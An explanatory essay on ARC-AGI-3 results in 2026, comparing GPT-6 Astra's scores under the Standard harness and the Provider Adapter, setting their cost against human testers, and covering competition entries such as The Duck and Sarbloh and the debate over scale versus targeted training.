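OpenAI thought its model was held back by the test's *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarizes older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as many output tokens.

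Some coverage compared that 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score is from the public games and the second is from the harder hidden ones. The foundation doesn't accept public scores as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter lets a model use memory features that its own developer designed, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

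| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With either harness, the maximum effort setting cost less than the setting with no thinking, although more thinking usually costs more. A model that thinks too little probably makes many more moves, and it has to process the game again for each one. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level.

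With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost far more. The 99.9% run works out at about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. Astra therefore cost about 19 times as much as a successful person. The foundation also estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but that comparison overstates the gap because OpenAI's prices have to cover chips, staff and profit as well as power.

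### Which Astra score counts?

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", citing its 99.9% score. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% on that harness is the better comparison, and it is still about eight times Sol's score. TNW adds that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so the harness mattered more than reasoning effort.

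Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is harsher, describing the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use and reporting warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. Those warnings don't match the foundation's account, in which the adapter only preserves and condenses what the model has already worked out. OpenAI's customers can use the same settings for any task.

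The 99.9% is legitimate under a rule Chollet had already set out in July, after OpenAI's experiment with Sol. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

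Ruling out custom harnesses makes good sense. In early trials, a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The gain came from the researchers' skill rather than the model's. Astra's adapter, however, contains no advice about games, and a person who forgot every plan after each move would also do badly. The 99.9% score is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do in ordinary use, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

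The foundation now reports both. In its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation calls the results a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### The 2026 competition

Astra cannot enter the foundation's competition, because entries must be open source and run without internet access. ARC Prize is offering $700,000 to the first eligible program that scores 100%, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page. Submissions closed on November 2, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on December 4, 2026.

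Scores in the competition have been much lower. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with The Duck, in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that The Duck scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games and that a newer entry, Sarbloh, scored 16.53. Both entries had nine hours on a single graphics card.

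Sarbloh does the opposite of what Tufa Labs recommends. Before the model receives a frame, hand-written code identifies the objects, tracks them and works out which areas are connected. The model gets these relations as facts. Guesses, such as which object the player controls, come with a test that the model can run in one move. Banwait thinks models fail mainly because they can't perceive the game properly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the opening level of one game as raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves and still failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. With a description of the objects and the ability to write code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

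That experiment had only one trial per condition, so its result is only suggestive. The foundation concluded the opposite from the Duke results, arguing that a model that can reach 97.1% through the existing format must be able to perceive the game. But a harness may do some of the perceiving for the model, so the Duke results don't prove this. Sarbloh's score is impressive for one graphics card, though Banwait deserves some of the credit for working out what the model needed to be told.

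### Scale or targeted training?

One reading of Astra's result is that the general growth of AI systems eventually produced the efficiency that Chollet's tests look for. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones, so Astra could not have prepared by studying those. It also seems to learn sensibly. It wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. Once it understood a game, it played it in fewer moves than most people. On this reading, though, "scale" has to include reinforcement learning and long reasoning at inference, because bigger training runs alone never produced good scores on ARC-AGI-1.

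OpenAI may instead have reached the score by training on many similar games. Nobody outside the company can inspect Astra's training data. The foundation says it tries to discount scores that come from preparing for the test "to the extent possible", but it can do little of this for a closed model. It already believes that developers' training covered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 densely enough to weaken both tests. A model that had practiced on a million invented grid games would need few moves to learn one more, so it would get full marks under the formula. It would score lower under Chollet's own definition, which counts that practice against the model.

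The evidence supports a claim between these two. Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind from very little play, which no model could do at the start of 2026, but the score doesn't measure how efficiently it acquired that ability. The speed of the improvement fits both readings, since a company can add a new kind of training data as quickly as it can improve a general method.

OpenAI could provide the most direct evidence by training two otherwise identical models, one with game-like puzzles in the training data and one without. The difference in their scores would show how much the practice helped. Outsiders could instead test Astra on games with no grid, or with rules that change during play. Practice on similar games would be a good explanation for Astra's advantage over people if its score collapsed on these new games, and a poor one if it kept its advantage.

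Results from ordinary work would help less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's successor, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher than Astra on a test of multi-step professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. But these are OpenAI's own figures, and professional work relies on years of knowledge, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

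To find out what part compute plays, the foundation would need to limit it, for example by giving each model a fixed amount per game and repeating the test at several limits, as Jones did with search in Hex. Astra's results at different effort levels are not a substitute, because the models that did less reasoning per move cost more overall.
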